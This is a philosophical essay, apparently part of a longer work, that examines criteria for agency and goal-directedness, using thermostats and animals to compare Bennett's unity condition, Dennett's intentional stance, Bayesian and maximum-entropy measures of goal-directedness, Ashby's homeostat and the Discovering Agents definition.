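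A high place on this scale requires a great many mechanisms. Descartes argued that a machine could never act sensibly in every situation, because its organs would need a special arrangement for each action, whereas reason is a universal instrument. Bennett agrees that a physical system needs a separate mechanism for each distinct rule of the form "in this environment, do that". But he denies that this rules out reason in a physical system, because a brain's working parts are very small and two mechanisms can share most of their matter. In his view, a universal instrument has to be a collection of particular ones.

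Some things may not meet a condition at all, even if it comes in degrees. In *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett points out that tall and short men differ only by degree, yet there are tall men. So he can consistently hold that thoughts and wants diminish gradually through the animal kingdom and that a thermostat has none.

However, a description in terms of thoughts and wants can fit an animal more or less well. In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett expects the concepts of belief and desire to apply strongly to humans and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and to give way lower down to weaker relatives of those concepts. The word "chair" fits a stool with a low back less well than it fits an armchair, but the stool doesn't have less of some quantity that makes things chairs. To conclude from a better fit that one animal has *more* of a mind than another, one must add the premise that fit measures an amount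 of something in the animal.

### Why the mechanisms must not be there by accident

Bennett later found that the unity condition was not enough. In his book *Linguistic Behaviour* he had described a lake whose behaviour preserves the local wildlife. He said that the only reason the lake has no goal is that a simple mechanistic pattern also covers its behaviour. Readers protested that this could not be the only reason, and he came to agree.

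He had left out explanation. For example, Joe might hate every city he knows that has a ward system of government, and no others, but hate each of the forty or so for a different reason. The generalisation would be true, but it would not explain why he hates Detroit or give any reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, an animal might contain many mechanisms that all bring it food by coincidence. Seeing it run and climb for food would then give us no reason to predict that it will dig for food.

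To solve this problem, the explanation must be that the animal has its food-getting mechanisms *because* they get it food. A common cause alone is not enough. One enormous mutation might, by an extremely unlikely chance, give an animal a whole set of these mechanisms, but some of them would still be no evidence for the others. Evolution can provide the right explanation, since mechanisms that brought food to an animal's ancestors survived for that reason. A designer who put them all in for the same purpose can too, so an artefact can qualify.

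Learning is an independent source. If an animal wants food and can learn what works, we can predict that it will use methods we have never seen it use, provided it has had some chance to discover them. Bennett thinks evolution without learning would also do in principle. A species might inherit thousands of finely adjusted responses and never alter one. Its members would cope well and seem intelligent until their surroundings changed in some relevant way, and a modest number of such changes would kill them. He bets that no such animals exist.

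On Nagel's account, a system that came together by accident could still be goal-directed. But Bennett holds that if a system's mechanisms came together by chance, no goal explains its behaviour, however many of them serve the same end, unless the system can learn.

### From thoughts and wants to agency

Bennett's argument needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about agency, for example that a system acts as an agent only when a belief and a desire explain what it does. The philosopher Donald Davidson's view of action could supply this premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Davidson called this desire and belief together the primary reason for the action. If only behaviour explained by such a reason counts as agency, a system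 that fails the unity condition is not an agent.

That premise is open to dispute. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) describes a disagreement between philosophers who explain actions by beliefs and desires and others who explain them by impersonal facts, such as how things should be or have been. The article proposes that there are two kinds of purposive action, one of which people do without being aware of reasons. Anyone who accepts agency of that kind can agree with everything Bennett says about thoughts and wants and still count simpler systems as agents.

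Bennett and Davidson also disagree about whether reasons explain actions by causing them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thought they must, because a person can have many reasons for an action but act on only one. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, holds that explanations by thoughts and wants bring behaviour under a generalisation of the form "whenever the animal is in this condition, it does whatever it thinks will achieve the goal", and that they are not causal. So an animal could fully satisfy the unity condition without acting from reasons in Davidson's causal sense.

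A shorter argument could treat having a goal as enough for agency, even without beliefs. In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett places belief and desire within a broader theory of goals, in which a system's surroundings may "register" on it without its having beliefs. He applies the unity condition to goals in this broad sense too. But the result conflicts with the thin notion of an intelligent agent, which counts thermostats as agents, because on Bennett's view an ordinary thermostat has no goal even in the broad sense.

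Either route gives a necessary condition for agency. Bennett says that thoughts and wants require more, perhaps including some physical overlap between the inner routes that serve the same goal, or a capacity to store information for later use. A system may therefore fail to be an agent because it has too few mechanisms, but it does not follow that adding mechanisms makes a system more of an agent.

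### Three objections and Bennett's replies

Davidson took Bennett to imply that a creature could stop counting as having thoughts and wants because someone discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. That would be odd, since a discovery about cats does not change what cats wanted last year. Bennett replies that Davidson misunderstood him. His claim depends on whether a single mechanism exists, so discovering one would show only that the creature never had the thoughts and wants we ascribed to it. This answers the objection, but it makes our judgements about animals depend on facts about their internal workings that we may be wrong about.

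Christopher Peacocke objected in *Demonstrative thought and psychological explanation* (1981) that Bennett's condition would rule out explaining a creature's behaviour by its intentions merely because the creature has only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that "one way" could mean two things. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that thought guides it. If it makes one kind of movement in response to a wide variety of sights, sounds and smells, it does look like a creature that thinks about flies, but then it also satisfies the unity condition, because the inputs don't all belong to a single sensory kind.

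With this reply, the argument favours systems with many different links between circumstances and movements, rather than systems with several means to a goal. The creature that responds to varied clues passes even though it has only one means of catching flies. Several kinds of movement would not help a creature whose inputs never varied, because it could match its movement to the occasion only by what Bennett calls magic. A system with several means usually has many links, since something has to settle which means to use, but the number of means is at best a rough guide to the number of links.

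Peacocke might support the point with the example of a creature that is generally clever but catches flies by a single reflex. In his 1993 comments, Bennett allows that if the rest of an animal's behaviour is complex enough to show beliefs and desires, it may be reasonable to explain a simple part of it in the same way. This seems right, but it means that a reflex could count as wanting in one animal and as merely mechanical in another, so we cannot always apply the unity condition to one kind of behaviour in isolation.

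The remaining doubt is that nobody has traced every path through an animal's nervous system, so perhaps we can never be confident that no single mechanism controls its search for food. Bennett thinks we have good reason for confidence, because the behaviour is too varied for a single mechanism to be credible. The movements include running, dodging, leaping, biting and keeping still, which use many different muscles or the same muscles in different ways, and the clues reach the animal through several senses.

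He also describes how to test this. Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell, and the smell usually comes from leopards. An investigator can give it other evidence of leopards, or change the situation so that it needs a different movement to escape. If it still does what is likely to save it, at once or after some chances to learn, then the generalisation about leopards holds where the one about the smell fails. Testing can also support the explanation based on a single stimulus. In *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), Bennett imagines an animal that gives an alarm call in response to dozens of apparently different stimuli. Observers might conclude that it calls when it has evidence of a predator, and then find that one faint smell or high-pitched sound was present every time. No finite set of trials can rule out such a discovery, but the same is true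 of most generalisations in biology.

### Does a mechanism always defeat a goal?

Step 2 of the argument is more doubtful than these replies. If true, it would be enough to disqualify the thermostat, but it is not obvious why a good mechanistic explanation should make a goal-based explanation of the same behaviour false. Both can be true, just as a dent in a car can be explained both by the bending of the steel and by the driver's haste. And since Bennett does not regard explanations by goals as causal, a goal-based explanation of the switch's closing does not conflict with a mechanistic account of its cause.

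Bennett's best support for step 2 is that the concepts of belief and desire are worthless unless they explain something. If the switching rule already explains everything the thermostat does, saying that the thermostat wants something explains nothing further. But Bennett's own test of an explanation is whether it could have supported a prediction. "The thermostat is trying to keep the room near 68" passes that test, because someone who knows only this can predict that the furnace will run longer if a window is open. To exclude this explanation, Bennett needs the stronger rule that an explanation counts only if it supports predictions that no better explanation supports.

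That rule could rest on a general preference for explanations that credit animals with less. But in *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett says he accepted such a preference for years and now thinks no deep truth underlies it. If two hypotheses predict different behaviour, we should find out which prediction is right. If they predict the same behaviour, we should choose the one that makes the animal less complex, unless something justifies the extra complexity. He compares the hypothesis that an animal has the concepts of one, two and three with the hypothesis that it also has the concept of four but can hardly ever use it. The second hypothesis adds a concept and something that blocks its use, so we should reject it unless we have further evidence for it.

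If the thermostat's wants were extra parts or states inside the device, they would do nothing, and simplicity would be a good reason to leave them out. But if "wants the room warmer" only describes what the switch and furnace do together, it adds nothing to the device, so simplicity gives no reason to call it false. Bennett's non-causal account of such explanations is closer to the second view.

*How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* contains an example that makes step 2 harder to defend. A predator threatens an animal, and a physiologist with almost perfect knowledge of the animal's brain predicts that it will go towards the tree and make climbing movements. But a small error in her prediction could be the difference between the animal holding on and slipping, so she can't say whether it will do anything likely to save itself. An observer who knows only what the animal wants can predict that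 it will do something to improve its chances, but perhaps not whether it will climb or lie still. Bennett says that neither basis for prediction is better, because they serve different interests.

He uses the example to defend goal-based descriptions of systems with many mechanisms, but the same difference can arise with one mechanism. Someone who knows the chameleon's mechanism to within a few degrees can predict that the tongue will shoot out roughly towards the fly, but not that it will hit. Someone who treats the fly as the goal and knows that chameleons usually succeed can predict a hit. With the thermostat, which also has one mechanism, a small error about the switch makes only a small error in the predicted room temperature, so knowing the goal improves the prediction much less.

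Bennett could answer that an exact statement of the chameleon's mechanism would also predict the hits, and that the goal helps only people who don't know the mechanism exactly. But the same is true of the animal with thousands of mechanisms, since the perfect physiologist would predict every successful escape one by one. Bennett would reply that she still misses what the escapes have in common. With the chameleon, her single rule already unites the catches, so the unity condition does mark a real difference between the cases, namely whether the goal is the only thing that unites the behaviour. Bennett would need another argument to show that a supposed goal is not a goal when something else also unites the behaviour.

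## Agency as what a goal-based description predicts

A goal-based description does not have to outperform a mechanistic one if it only has to predict well. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, held that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent.

He compares three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and facts about what the system is made of. This always works in principle, but is often impractical. From the design stance, we assume that the system works as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act on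 those beliefs to get what it wants.

The intentional stance often leaves several possibilities open. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable, and an observer can predict only that a good player will choose one of them. But the stance works, at least a little, on a surprising range of things. Dennett's examples include clams, apple trees and lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground".

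### The lectern and the thermostat

Although the strategy works on lightning, it still excludes some objects. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. But we already knew that it wouldn't move, and we chose the belief and desire to fit, so the description gives us no new predictive power.

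A householder who knows nothing about how a thermostat works can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. An engineer can predict the same thing without mentioning beliefs. Dennett finds it intolerable that the same device should be a believer for the householder but not for the engineer. He answers that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

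The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics, as engineers predict a thermostat. He asked whether we lack beliefs from their point of view, since they don't need to mention beliefs to predict what we do. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern. They could predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without seeing that indefinitely many other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. We describe that pattern by mentioning what the broker wants.

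Dennett calls the thermostat as degenerate a case as could hold our attention for more than a moment. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on, then objects that even this is too much, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler.

### What versatility adds

After this correction, the thermostat can believe only that something is too F or too G, and that doing K will make it more F. These letters have no fixed meaning. The same mechanism, connected to a different sensor and output, can regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states are about heat only because someone attached it to a heat sensor and a boiler.

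Dennett then gives the device an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

These additions make its internal states harder to reinterpret. The state that stands for a cold room can now arise from shivering people, a complaint or a fact about Winnipeg, and can lead to lighting the boiler or ordering fuel. The system could not regulate a water tank without changes to its organisation, because a tank has no shivering occupants. Dennett treats the device's states as symbols that we can interpret in various ways. The more connections the device has, the fewer interpretations fit them all, until in practice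 only one remains, although others are always possible in principle. At that point, he says, the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

The enriched device and its surroundings constrain each other. If we hold the device in one state, it works properly only in very specific surroundings. If we let its state vary and move it somewhere else, its sensors detect the change and shift it into a state that suits the new place. Dennett sees no "magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a person. He thinks they differ only in degree, but so greatly that understanding the thermostat teaches us very little about how a person is organised inside.

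On this account, versatility makes a system's states more definitely about one thing, and extra means count only as far as they do this. The thermostat with a back-up heater could run a tank with two pumps just as well, starting the first when the tank is 66% full and the second at 62%, so its second heater does little to make its states about heat. The house controller is harder to transfer to the tank, because its estimates connect the blinds with sunshine and the windows with the air outside, and pumps don't behave like blinds or windows.

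The controller that learns which device warms the room fits the account less well. It adapts to new surroundings, as the enriched thermostat does, but it could learn to regulate water as easily as heat. If someone connected it to a float and some pumps, it would learn which pumps fill the tank and use those. So the ability to acquire new means may make a system's states less specifically about one subject.

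Dennett's example also adds new senses and new actions together, and the senses alone might account for much of the effect. A thermostat with an eye, an ear and some knowledge of geography would be hard to use on a water tank even if it could only switch on one boiler. Bennett's reply to Peacocke had a similar result, since a creature with only one way of catching flies could pass his test if it responded to varied enough clues.

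### Is usefulness enough?

Bennett also values goal-based descriptions for the predictions they make possible, but he thinks their usefulness justifies them only when the unity condition is also met. A thermostat doesn't meet it, so Bennett thinks Dennett is wrong to take the intentional stance towards one, though he doesn't side with those who get furious about it.

Dennett's reply about the Martians partly supports Bennett. The Martians miss a pattern because many different movements could have carried out the same order for shares. If that is why the pattern matters, an engineer who knows a thermostat's switching rule misses nothing comparable, because the rule covers every case in which the switch closes.

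Dennett could point out that the pattern extends beyond one device. A thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with a microchip work differently, yet both keep rooms near the chosen temperature. But we can already describe what they have in common from the design stance, without mentioning wants, because both are built to turn on the heat when the room gets colder than the setting. So the intentional stance seems to be only a convenience, at least for the thermostat.

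In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replied to Bennett and another commentator, but focused on how evolution relates to goal-based explanations. He said that a reply doing justice to the details would need to be as long as both commentaries combined.

### Agent or device?

Neither philosopher gives a number for how useful a goal-based description is. *Agents and Devices* proposes one, based on the probability of the behaviour that someone has observed. A device description gives a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent description gives something that the system tries to maximise, and derives the outputs from that. Let *M*<sub>d</sub> be the average probability of the observed outputs under all the device descriptions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let *M*<sub>g</sub> be the same for the agent descriptions. If "agent" and "device"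 start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions have four possible goals, one for each balloon. In these descriptions, the triangle usually takes a best step towards its goal but sometimes makes a mistake, and all error rates are treated as equally likely beforehand. The device descriptions predict each move from only the previous move and what is in the cell ahead. These two inputs have 24 combinations, and each combination can be followed by any of four moves, so there are 4<sup>24</sup>, or about 300 trillion, possible rules without errors. The device descriptions also allow for errors.

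Suppose, for example, that the triangle takes ten steps, each the only best step towards the red balloon. The red balloon has a prior probability of 1/4. The probability that all ten steps are correct, averaged over all error rates, is 1/11. So *M*<sub>g</sub> is at least 1/44.

The value of *M*<sub>d</sub> depends on how varied the steps are. If the triangle was in the same situation at every step, for example moving right with an empty cell ahead, and kept moving right, then *M*<sub>d</sub> is 1/286 and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.87 or a little higher. If the ten steps instead include five situations, each occurring twice and getting the same response both times, the device description has to fit five separate reactions, with a probability of 1/10 for each. *M*<sub>d</sub> then falls to 1/100,000, and the probability of an agent rises above 0.999. The goal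 is more useful here because it accounts for five reactions at once. Bennett gives a similar reason for mentioning goals, but he would reject the goal where there is only one reaction, whereas the formula still favours it.

The results for some of the actual trajectories are below. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower number means a better description.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Result |
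|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, overwhelmingly |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Changing goals on the way, if agents have only one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changing goals on the way, if agents can switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
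| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, probability 0.92 |

The 66-step route counts as an agent's despite its detours because the blue balloon is hard to reach. The triangle that changed its goal counts as a device or an agent depending on whether the agent descriptions allow the goal to change. Both kinds of description fit random movement badly, so the 0.92 means only that the device description fits it slightly less badly.

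In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the device description did much better than the agent descriptions. An observer might still say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, and the run was not quite a fair test of that goal, because the only goals in the agent descriptions were the four balloons.

### Why the thermostat is near the boundary

To extend the method beyond grids, *Agents and Devices* suggests giving each description a starting weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The thermostat could then be classed either way, because the device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as long as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

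More observation will not help much, because the two descriptions predict nearly the same behaviour. If they predicted exactly the same behaviour, their relative probability would never change. The probability that the thermostat is an agent would stay at 1/2 if the descriptions were equally long, and at 2/3 if the goal were one bit shorter. A probability of 1/2 means that the two descriptions are equally probable, not that the thermostat is half an agent.

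A falling stone is clearly a device, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is at the other extreme. It can play at a high level by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. So by this measure a purely reactive system can clearly be an agent.

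Description length alone does not settle where the boundary between agents and devices lies. Anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding a general program that works out the best action for a given goal. The device description therefore need never be longer than the agent description by more than the length of that program. *Agents and Devices* suggests also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. This would favour agent descriptions too much, because the method does not count the time agents spend planning, so the paper suggests an extra penalty for the length of the goal. These changes are reasonable, but different penalties would put the boundary in different places.

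Adding a back-up heater could raise or lower a thermostat's degree of agency. The device description needs another rule, "below 62 degrees, turn on the electric heater", while the goal stays as short as before. But the goal predicts the behaviour less well. An agent that wanted the room at 68 would start the electric heater as soon as the furnace failed, but this system waits until the room has cooled to 62. We could add a desire to save electricity, but that would lengthen the goal. With the house controller, "keep the room warm as cheaply as possible" correctly predicts raised blinds on a sunny winter morning and a lit heater on a dark one. Another means therefore strengthens the agent description if the goal predicts when the system will use it.

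### Goal-directedness in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal's predictions with random guessing and leaves out the device description. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a utility function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For each average utility that some policy can attain, MEG uses the most random policy that attains it. These maximum entropy policies predict how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, so a system that pursues the goal clumsily can still count as goal-directed.

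For a single choice among *n* actions, the definition comes to

MEG = max<sub>*q*</sub> E[log<sub>2</sub> *q*(action | situation) − log<sub>2</sub>(1/*n*)].

Here *q* ranges over the maximum entropy policies, and E is the average over the situations and actions that actually occur. If the system makes several decisions, their terms are added together. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits.

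In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Its MEG is 1 bit if it always goes towards the cheese and about 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time.

A simple thermostat gives the same result as the perfect mouse. Suppose the room is cold half the time and warm half the time, and the thermostat turns a heater on when the room is cold and leaves it off when the room is warm. The utility is 1 if the room ends up comfortable and 0 if it doesn't. The policy with the highest utility takes the same actions as the thermostat, so it gives each of them a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. A random guess gives each action a probability of 1/2, whose logarithm is −1. The difference is 1 bit in both situations, so MEG is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

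A thermostat with its wires crossed, which heats a warm room and lets a cold one get colder, gets the same score. MEG treats minimizing utility as just as goal-directed as maximizing it, because either result is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this can give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

The other case is the marble in a bowl, which also scores 1 bit if we take the situation to be "pushed left" or "pushed right", the action to be the direction in which the marble rolls, and the utility to be 1 for reaching the bottom. The definition lets us treat any variable as a candidate decision, so it does not solve the equilibrium problem.

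### Adding a second heater

Suppose the thermostat gets a second heater that is just as good as the first, and needs only one of them at a time. It now has three possible actions, so a random guess gives each a probability of 1/3. The comparison with random guessing therefore contributes log<sub>2</sub>3, or about 1.58 bits, in each situation.

When the room is warm, leaving both heaters off is the only good action. The goal predicts it with certainty, so the score is the full 1.58 bits. When the room is cold, turning on either heater works. The maximum entropy policy gives each a probability of 1/2, even if the thermostat always uses the same one. This uncertainty lowers the score by 1 bit, to 0.58. The average is about 1.08 bits, slightly more than with one heater.

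All of the increase comes from the warm room, where the thermostat uses neither heater. Leaving everything off now scores higher because there is one more heater that a random choice could have turned on. In the cold room the score falls from 1 bit to 0.58, because two of the three possible choices would have warmed the room.

If *p* is the fraction of time the room is cold, the total is log<sub>2</sub>3 − *p*. When the room is cold more than about 58% of the time, the total is below 1 bit, so a second heater would lower the score.

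Other third options make it clearer what MEG rewards. In this table the room is again cold half the time.

| Thermostat's options | Cold room | Warm room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, heater | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Off, heater, second heater | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1.08 |
| Off, heater, a button that does nothing | 1.58 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Off, heater, a device that always makes the room uncomfortable | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

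Adding a useless button to the thermostat raises its MEG score as much as adding a second heater does, and adding a harmful device that it never uses raises the score more. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and they note that larger decision problems give more opportunity to see such evidence. The scores make sense as a measure of evidence, but they would be a strange scale of agency, because someone could make a thermostat more of an agent by adding outputs that it never uses.

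Choosing between means has a clearer effect. Suppose the house controller can do nothing, raise the blinds or light the heater, and the room is warm half the time, cold on a sunny day a quarter of the time, and cold on a dark day a quarter of the time. If utility depends only on temperature, both the blinds and the heater are good choices in the sun, and the controller scores about 1.33 bits, as does a cruder one that lights the heater whenever the room is cold. If utility also depends on cost, each situation has one best action, and the house controller scores 1.58 bits while the cruder one scores less. So a system's MEG score can reflect that it selects its means well, provided that the goal includes what makes one means better than another.

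The experiments by MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that having more ways to succeed can lower the MEG score. In a grid of 4 by 10 squares, a program starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and the best policy for each scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 in natural-logarithm units. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall by saying that success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more policies succeed. The small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation.

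They also had an algorithm search for the utility function that best predicted the program's moves. With this method, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35, however wide the goal was. With a wide goal, the best policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal. In a separate experiment, they made the program choose more of its moves at random, and both kinds of score fell towards zero.

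### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a score like MEG describes how well a formal model fits a system and does not measure an underlying property of the system.

Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are weaker. In the first, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so every route is equally good and random wandering looks the same as a search for cheese. They acknowledge that MEG is 0 here, but object that 0 is also the highest score possible in that grid, so all behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese. That seems to misread the scale, on which 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. In the second, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that the verdict depends on whether we say the mouse affects its utility.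 But if both directions have the same utility, the only maximum entropy policy is the random one, so MEG is 0 on either description. The first example does show a limitation of MEG, though. A mouse that would hunt for cheese wherever there was some gets no credit in an empty grid, much as Scheffler's cat gets none for waiting at a hole from which no mouse comes.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. A thermostat's behaviour might fit the goals of holding 68 degrees, staying between 66 and 70, or keeping the pipes from freezing. Observers can't tell such goals apart unless they see a situation in which each goal would lead to a different action. MacDermott and colleagues found this when the program's behaviour made their wide goal look narrow. They also accept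 that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. With a rich enough set of utility functions, every policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice, each of which must take the other's choice into account. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the standard method cannot handle, and the known workarounds require an extremely large amount of computation when there are many possible decisions. This is a problem for systems that try to outguess each other, but it matters less for a thermostat, which has no rival.

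Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so the goal has no unique signature. They admit that the kind of program they used might explain the failure. The test also involved only two artificial tasks and the raw weights, so it gives limited reason to expect the same failure with a thermostat, whose sensor and switch are easy to identify.

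They expect defenders to reply that such measures can be useful even if goal-directedness is elusive in theory. They are open to this, as long as people state a measure's assumptions and use it only where those assumptions are appropriate. MacDermott and colleagues already partly take this position, because they present MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and say a low score need not mean a system lacks goals.

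Dennett can also accept much of the criticism. He allows that two different interpretations of someone's beliefs may predict behaviour about equally well, and insists only that how well each one works is an objective fact. The thermostat's score is objective in the same way, since once someone has listed its situations, actions and utilities, anyone who does the calculation will get 1 bit. But the calculation cannot settle whether the list of actions should include a button that does nothing, and including it raises the score to 1.08 bits.

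MEG is also limited because it uses only the situations that actually occur. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing a system's surroundings might distinguish its true goals from others that happen to fit, because a true goal should still predict what the system does after the change.

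## Agency as changing the means when their effects change

Suppose someone replaces the heater in a thermostat's circuit with a device that cools the room on a cold evening. At 66 degrees the switch closes as usual, the device starts, and the room gets colder. The switch opens only at 70, so the device runs all night, whereas most people would turn it off within minutes.

Predictive measures of agency use only what a system does in situations that actually occur, so they miss this difference unless someone makes the swap. On another view of agency, the response to the swap matters most. On this view, an agent acts as it does because of the act's effects, so it would act differently if those effects were different. The thermostat's switch closes because the thermostat has cooled, whether or not closing it warms the room.

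Adding a spare heater doesn't change this. An electric heater that starts at 62 degrees may stop the room from getting colder, but the cooling device keeps running.

### Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could cope with reversals of this kind. It had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. The magnet's position set the current that its unit sent to every unit, including itself, and the currents the unit received pushed its magnet. After a push, the magnets either settled near the centre or swung to the ends of their range, depending on the strength and direction of the connections.

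Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to survive, such as its body temperature. In the machine, the positions of the magnets represented these variables.

1. While a magnet stays within its limits, its unit's connections stay as they are.
2. If the magnet passes a limit, a stepping switch in the unit moves to its next position, which changes the strength or direction of a connection. Ashby chose the values at random beforehand.
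3. If the magnet is still outside its limits a few seconds later, the switch moves again.
4. Once the magnet settles within its limits, the switch stops and the new connections remain.

Each switch had 25 positions, so the four together had 25<sup>4</sup>, or 390,625, combinations.

Ashby could treat one unit as an animal and another as its surroundings, and reverse by hand the effect of the first on the second. A simplified model with two units shows why the machine recovers. Let *x* be the animal's deviation from the centre and *y* that of its surroundings, and suppose they change at the rates

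d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *x* and d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *y*.

Both return to zero after a push if *ab* is less than 1, and a small deviation grows if *ab* is more than 1. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −2, the pair is stable. If Ashby reverses the surroundings, so that *b* = 2, then *ab* is 2 and the deviation grows until *x* passes its limit. The switch then changes *a* repeatedly until its value is below 1/2, which makes the pair stable again. If the available values are spread evenly between −2 and 2, five in eight of them are below 1/2.

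So a system can find a new means without foresight. The homeostat needs only a signal of failure, a supply of variations and a rule that leaves a successful setting alone. It has no representation of what a connection will do, and its switch has no information about which direction to try. The machine also found new stable settings when Ashby joined two of its magnets so that they had to move together.

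This way of searching has drawbacks. The homeostat keeps the first setting that works, even if a later one would work better, and it does not store settings that worked before. It rejects a setting only after an essential variable has left its limits, which could kill an animal. The search also becomes very slow when many units have to be right at once. If each of four units has a one-in-five chance of a good setting, and all four must be good at the same time, the machine needs 625 tries on average. If each unit could keep its own good setting while the others went on searching, each would need about five.

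Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, say that a designed system can change its behaviour with experience and still run into limits that its designer imposed. This is true of the homeostat, since Ashby chose both the limits on the magnets and the connections it could try. But the objection concerns whose goal the homeostat pursues, and the homeostat still changes its means to that goal. Di Paolo and Iizuka also discuss a robot model built on a related principle, in which a loss of internal stability triggers local changes in the robot's neural connections.

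### A definition that can be tested by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) turns the idea into a formal definition. Agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

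The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75. Each choice now usually moves the mouse the opposite way, just as reversing the heater gives the thermostat's actions the opposite effect. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the ice should choose left.

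An ordinary causal diagram of the mouse's situation has an arrow from its choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. *Discovering Agents* adds a variable for the mechanism behind each of these three: the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. If changing the ice changes the mouse's rule, the diagram gets an arrow from the ice to the rule. The mouse can learn about the ice over many earlier trials, so the cause still comes before its effect, even though the ice acts after the choice in each trial.

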